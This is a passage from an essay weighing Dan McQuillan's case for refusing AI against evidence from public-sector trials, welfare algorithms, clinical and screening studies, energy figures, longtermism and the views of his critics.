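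In the largest official trial, 20,000 civil servants received Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's models, in late 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day. If half a million civil servants saved that much, the total would equal the work of nearly 30,000 people. But the participants estimated their own savings, and a few minutes scattered through the day do not add up to a job that an office can do without, though a finance minister could easily treat the total as 30,000 posts to cut. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade, which had 1,000 licences, found no robust evidence that the time saved had improved productivity.

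In March 2025, three months before the findings of the Copilot trial came out, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced a 15% cut in the civil service's running costs by the end of the decade. She said that about 10,000 jobs could go, partly through the use of AI. This timing is good evidence for McQuillan's view that cuts do not depend on proof that the technology works. But 10,000 jobs is only about 2% of the civil service, and the Treasury had other reasons to want savings. If AI was just an excuse, many of the cuts would have happened without it.

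In *Public policymaking*, written for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British anti-poverty charity, McQuillan predicts that officials will use language models to simulate consultation, through "hallucinatory" readings of what the public has submitted. The government has since built a tool called Consult that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. In May 2025 the government reported that Consult had analysed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation and produced nearly the same results as officials. If accurate, this shows that the tool can sort responses well, but not whether ministers take any notice of them.

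British officials have also abandoned tools that disappointed them. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that ministers had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes for the welfare system, including one meant to speed up disability payments. These decisions count against McQuillan's certainty that chatbots would harm public services.

### Fraud scores and chatbots

McQuillan's strongest examples of harm in public services involve risk-scoring systems rather than chatbots. The Dutch tax authority used a predictive algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for checking, and a foreign nationality could raise a claimant's risk score. Officials then demanded full repayment from thousands of families, often over small errors, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The city of Rotterdam scored welfare recipients on 315 characteristics to decide whom to investigate.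 These cases are poor evidence about ChatGPT, because a chatbot could get every fact wrong without selecting anyone for investigation.

His Australian example, the scheme known as Robodebt, did not involve machine learning. It took a person's annual income and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those spent on benefits, and the system would demand money back. The damage came from this simple calculation and from officials who made claimants prove they did not owe the money. The government raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, far more than the tens of thousands McQuillan says were wrongly accused. He credits a campaign and an eventual public inquiry with stopping the scheme, but the government abandoned the method in 2019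 after a court challenge, well before the inquiry began.

He has given two answers to the objection that these systems differ from chatbots. The first, technical answer, in *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*, is that chatbots and predictive systems both do the same statistical pattern-finding, with no grasp of causes. Even if that is true, we can infer little about harm from it, because harm depends on what an institution does with the output. Stürmer and Carrigan (2023) made a related criticism in their review of *Resisting AI*, finding too little detailed technical analysis to support the book's claims about social effects.

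His second answer, in *Predicted benefits, proven harms* (2023), is much better. He argues that AI's "real product is precaritisation", whether it threatens someone's job or decides someone's benefits. Both kinds of system are meant to let an institution deal with more people using less human judgement. *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (2022), an extract from his book, similarly argues that AI appeals to the state because bureaucracies already work by reducing people to categories and acting on them at scale. Robodebt supports this argument because its technology was so crude.

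The second answer also suggests where a chatbot could do similar harm. If it summarises a disability claim and leaves out the most important symptom, an overworked official may refuse the claim without opening the file. The result is the same as if an algorithm had scored the claimant and led to the refusal. Whether this happens depends on how much time officials have to read the original and how easily claimants can appeal. Staff cuts would reduce that time and make appeals harder.

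## The call to refuse AI, and its critics

McQuillan thinks regulation and public ownership concede too much, though someone could accept everything he says about Kenyan labellers, job cuts and fraud scores and still prefer them to refusal. *How can AI become a "machinery of the commons"?* includes a 2022 passage in which he wants to go beyond "the timid idea of AI governance". He objects that governance starts by accepting the systems people already live under, and he expects no help from "liberal mechanisms of regulation and reform".

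### AI Realism and the case against balance

McQuillan adapted the term "AI Realism" from a phrase of Mark Fisher's, a British cultural theorist who also taught at Goldsmiths. In *Capitalist Realism* (2009), Fisher argued that people could no longer imagine a workable alternative to capitalism, and that this helped keep capitalism in place. McQuillan sees the same resignation in commentators who say ChatGPT is here to stay. A university that assumes AI is permanent, for example, will write guidance on how to use it without asking whether to buy it.

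This fairly describes a common habit, but it doesn't show that AI is easy to get rid of. Even if a university cancels its licence, nobody can recall the models that people have already downloaded to their own computers.

McQuillan repeated his call to drop "balance" almost word for word in June 2023, still on the premise that AI's benefits are speculative and its harms proven. The best-documented harms he cited came from predictive algorithms, but the benefits people were then debating were mostly those of chatbots. When he wrote the essay, it was reasonable to call ChatGPT's benefits "speculative".

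In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, published a study of 39,849 patient visits. Some clinicians had an assistant, built on an OpenAI model, that checked their notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among these clinicians than among those without the assistant. Although patients did not report significantly better recoveries and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, the reduction in errors is a measured social benefit of AI in ordinary clinics.

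The evidence from education is more mixed. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and some with neither. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. In a later exam without help, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. The hint-giving version avoided most of this loss but produced no clear gain. McQuillan could cite the plain chatbot's exam result, but the experiment also shows that the harm depended on the chatbot's design.

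### The energy bill

McQuillan asks whether it is justifiable to burn energy at "eye-watering" rates. The word almost certainly comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was describing financial costs. Hetzner (2023), in *ChatGPT moves to cash in on its fame as OpenAI launches plan*, quotes Altman's post of 5 December 2022: "The compute costs are eye-watering." According to Reuters (2023), Altman put them at a couple of cents or more per conversation. Very little of that can have been for electricity, since two cents buys 200 watt-hours at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, and a widely repeated estimate from 2023 was about 3 watt-hours per query. By June 2023 McQuillan was writing of "eye-watering levels of computation", which is closer to what Altman meant.

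In the same article he says that training a model emits, at a minimum, as much carbon as planeloads of transatlantic passengers. The 2019 paper he links to, by Emma Strubell and colleagues, doesn't support "minimum". They estimated that training BERT emitted about as much as one passenger's flight across the United States, and only an exhaustive search for a better model design emitted as much as hundreds of passengers' flights. But a later estimate for GPT-3, 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide, amounts to several hundred passengers' return flights across the Atlantic, so the comparison suits the larger models.

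The companies' own figures for a single query are now small. Altman said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, and Google reported 0.24 for a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot that August. If a clinician in Nairobi needed ten queries for one patient, they would use about as much electricity as a 10-watt bulb does in 20 minutes. ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, which at Altman's figure comes to

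2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh × 365 ≈ 0.31 terawatt-hours a year.

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). Producing chatbot text therefore used less than a thousandth of that total. But the per-query figures leave out training and video, and an AI agent that works on a program for hours can use far more electricity than a short answer.

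The growth in total electricity use gives McQuillan a better argument. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the agency's projection that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or roughly 380 terawatt-hours, which is more than Britain uses in a year. The clinic's share of this new demand would be easy to justify, but the whole would be much harder, and the companies' figures don't show how much of the new capacity will go to uses like the clinic's.

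### Scientific models

AI's successes in science complicate the case for refusing it. In a 2026 post, McQuillan responds by distinguishing LLMs from narrow models, whose predictions scientists check by experiment. The best-known narrow model is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Tech Policy Press' *The Silicon Illusion* points out that AlphaFold 2 has predicted 200 million structures, of which laboratories could verify only a fraction. But scientists don't need to check every one. In 2020 the developers entered AlphaFold 2 in a competition to predict structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, and it did far better than its rivals. Such tests show how far scientists can trust its other predictions, at least for similar proteins.

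A bigger problem with McQuillan's distinction is that whether a model is narrow doesn't determine whether its work is checked. Language models also produce work that others can check, including mathematical proofs. And some narrow models score people, which McQuillan objects to in his book. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women, an AI system gave each mammogram in one group a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, and screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group. It also had fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, though that difference could be due to chance.

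The Dutch tax authority's algorithm scored people too. In Sweden a high score meant that a second reviewer checked a woman's case, while in the Netherlands it could bring a family a ruinous demand for money. The mathematics of scoring doesn't explain that difference, so it can't by itself justify refusing both.

### Intelligence, empire and the far future

The objection to artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes beyond any particular use. McQuillan traces the idea itself to the history of IQ and eugenics.

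Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, developed statistical methods to rank people by inherited ability. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single "general intelligence" lay behind people's scores on different tests. American eugenicists later used intelligence tests to argue for forced sterilisation and limits on immigration. The link between this history and AI is sometimes direct. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a study of GPT-4 by Microsoft researchers, took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 academics that also asserted average differences in IQ between racial groups.

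Many longtermists expect AGI to determine how the far future goes. In an interview for PopSci's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres describes AGI as the "savior" in the longtermist story. Torres adds that longtermists helped create the danger they now fear by promoting AGI until billionaires funded it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's arithmetic helps to explain McQuillan's charge that longtermists count people's present vulnerability as nothing. In 2013 Bostrom took 10¹⁶ as a low estimate of the number of future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people now. McQuillan is unfair to the principle, since this sum counts a present life exactly as much as a future one. But future lives so outnumber present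 ones that he is nearly right about the effect, at least for anyone who relies on the arithmetic alone. Many longtermists don't, and also give money to fight malaria.

None of this establishes his forecast that AI is leading to eugenic policy. McQuillan would need to show how a government would get from present systems to such a policy. In his June 2023 article, he argues that AI is good at ranking people into superior and inferior, and that desperate governments will want quick technical answers just as the far right gains power. This could happen, but it is a forecast about governments, and the ancestry of AGI adds little to it. He also relies on "necropolitics", the Cameroonian theorist Achille Mbembe's term for the power to decide who may live and who must die, which covers welfare cuts and border deaths as well as eugenics. Evidence that an algorithm made poor people poorer would support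 the charge of necropolitics but not the narrower charge of eugenics.

An idea's ancestry also can't settle whether it is true. Galton and his follower Karl Pearson, another eugenicist, developed the correlation coefficient, which medical researchers now use every day. Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index, which gives McQuillan some of his best support, is built on it. The same goes for the dangers people associate with AGI. Whether an AI system could escape its operators' control depends on what it can do and how they guard it, and longtermists could be right about that risk even if they are wrong about the value of the far future. McQuillan wrote in 2023 that deep learning was not on the way to "civilisation-threatening superintelligence", but he needs evidence about the systems to support this claim, and progress since then has made it much harder to assume.

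### What his critics say

Some of McQuillan's sharpest critics share much of his politics. In their 2023 review of *Resisting AI*, Stürmer and Carrigan praise his explanations of machine learning and take his worries about welfare seriously, but they find the link between AI and fascism "tenuous". They argue that he rarely goes beyond older anti-fascist criticism of bureaucracy and so loses sight of what is new about the technology. They are most interested in his remark that AI worsens social contradictions which fascism "will claim to solve", and they regret that he doesn't develop it. On that view, fascists would benefit from AI's damage without AI itself being fascist.

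They also find his alternatives disappointing and "nebulous". They wish he had asked whether AI could help with decentralised coordination or a fairer distribution of resources. Instead, his advice amounts to "Don't do it", which they think may be right but find "intellectually unsatisfying".

Carrigan went further the next year in *Against Dan McQuillan's AI realism and for Holly Lewis's AI realism*, objecting first to the phrase McQuillan borrowed from Mark Fisher. Fisher's idea goes back, through the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, to the critic Fredric Jameson, who suggested in 1994 that people found it easier to imagine the ruin of the earth than the end of late capitalism. Jameson thought this might be due to "some weakness in our imaginations", which people could perhaps overcome. Carrigan thinks Fisher turned this observation into a suffocating mood and a catchphrase, and that McQuillan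 inherited the problem.

Carrigan prefers Holly Lewis's meaning of "AI realism", from her essay in the socialist journal Spectre. Lewis wants critics to learn how the models work, to see them as products of a profit-seeking economy, to measure their effects over months and years instead of centuries, and to admit mistakes. Carrigan's main charge is that critics who set out to explain away whatever the models can do will have to keep changing their standards or stop taking evidence seriously, which ends in "anti-empiricism". He wants critics to work with the technology as it spreads, particularly in universities, to limit the damage. He accepts that this risks making AI seem normal.

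The charge has some force against McQuillan's recent work. In the abstract for his March 2026 talk, he still calls AI "functionally incapable of delivering on its claims". That is fair to some of the industry's claims, but as a blanket statement it doesn't account for the Nairobi clinics or the Swedish trial. He does still engage with the technology, though. He helps run a Goldsmiths seminar, the Centre for Philosophy and Critical Thought's *CPCT Research Seminar 2026-27*, where participants read technical documents on AI alongside critical philosophy and newcomers are given introductory videos on how neural networks operate.

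The software developer Danilo Campos made a more practical objection in December 2023. He said that critics who call AI useless lose credibility with everyone "whose lived experience of using the tools disproves the critique" (quoted in Willison, 2023). There are now many such people. The Philosophical Salon cites a 2025 report by the security company UpGuard in which more than 80% of workers said they used AI tools their employer had not authorised.

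The fact that people use chatbots doesn't prove that chatbots are useful, since a worker can save an hour with one and leave a colleague to find the mistakes. But Campos is right that overstatement does harm. A reader whose program now runs because of ChatGPT will not believe that it produces only "baseless assertions", and may then ignore what McQuillan says about employers.

Molly White, a writer known for criticism of cryptocurrency, takes a position between the two. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, she finds the tools "kind of useful" but doubts that this justifies the harm. The Berkman Klein Center's summary of the essay (2024) quotes her warning that outright dismissal weakens criticism. She reaches her sceptical conclusion by weighing benefits against harms, which McQuillan tells critics to stop doing. Her method also lets her change her mind. Both the benefits and the harms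 have grown since April 2024, as the tools have improved greatly and data centres have multiplied.

### People's councils and decomputing

The oldest part of McQuillan's positive programme is "socially useful production". The idea is best known in Britain from the Lucas Plan of 1976, in which Lucas Aerospace workers facing redundancy proposed about 150 other products the company could make, including heat pumps and kidney machines. Management rejected the plan. McQuillan likes that the workers asked what people needed before deciding what to build.

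People's councils would give workers and communities this kind of say over AI. In *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*, McQuillan describes them as a form of accountability that "refuses to be sidelined". Members would start from their own experience, ask difficult questions about a system and propose alternatives. He says less about who would sit on a council or what would happen if an employer ignored it, so the complaint about vagueness still applies.

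Trade unions offer a more definite model. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, American film and television writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI but lets writers choose to use it with the company's consent. The contract gives workers power over the technology without abolishing it. Winning it depended on a union strong enough to stop production, which most people affected by a welfare algorithm don't have.

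McQuillan was once more hopeful about the technology. In *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid* (2021), he proposed that workers' and people's councils could reclaim machine learning "for the purposes of non-fascist living". By June 2023 he was writing about a movement to replace AI, though he still thought that "another computing is possible".

Since 2024 McQuillan has called his programme decomputing. At a workshop in Malmö that June, according to HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024), he presented it as "a logic for resisting datacentres" and a reason to constrain computing that is out of balance with social and environmental justice. In January 2025 he offered it as the alternative to the British government's AI plan. In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, he extends the argument to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting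 body. He thinks governments are easy to replace with AI because they are already centralised and deal in abstractions.

He applied the same thinking to his own workplace in a seminar at Goldsmiths on 11 June 2025. *The role of the University is to resist AI* (McQuillan, 2025) draws on *Tools for Conviviality*, a 1973 book by the social critic Ivan Illich. Illich counted institutions such as schools as tools, along with drills and power stations, and called a tool convivial if people could use it for their own purposes without coming to depend on it. McQuillan argues that decades of market-minded policy had already made education standardised and mechanical, so it should surprise nobody that students hand their thinking to a machine. The Turkish exam results support his worry about dependence. They also suggest that universities have options between banning chatbots and handing them out,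 which Carrigan would rather they explored.

His 2026 work is broader still. In *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum*, McQuillan (2026) combines degrowth, a planned reduction in production and consumption, with "deautomatisation" and convivial technology. He also rejects digital sovereignty, the policy of building national alternatives to American technology companies, because he thinks it helps "emerging technofascism". This separates him from reformers such as Shearer and Davies, who want to change who owns AI. In his March talk he went beyond AI and proposed bringing all of society's energy and water under social control. He took decomputing further that September in the preprint *Beyond AI*.

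Since 2023 McQuillan has continued to advocate refusing AI and forming councils, and he still believes that AI serves a political project. He has largely given up on reclaiming machine learning, and his main target has moved from the chatbot to the data centres behind it. This gives his supporters something more practical to do, because residents can oppose a data centre through the planning process, which they can't do with the idea of AGI. But calling computing "out of balance" implies that some computing is in balance, and a council choosing between a hospital's screening system and a video generator would need to compare their benefits.
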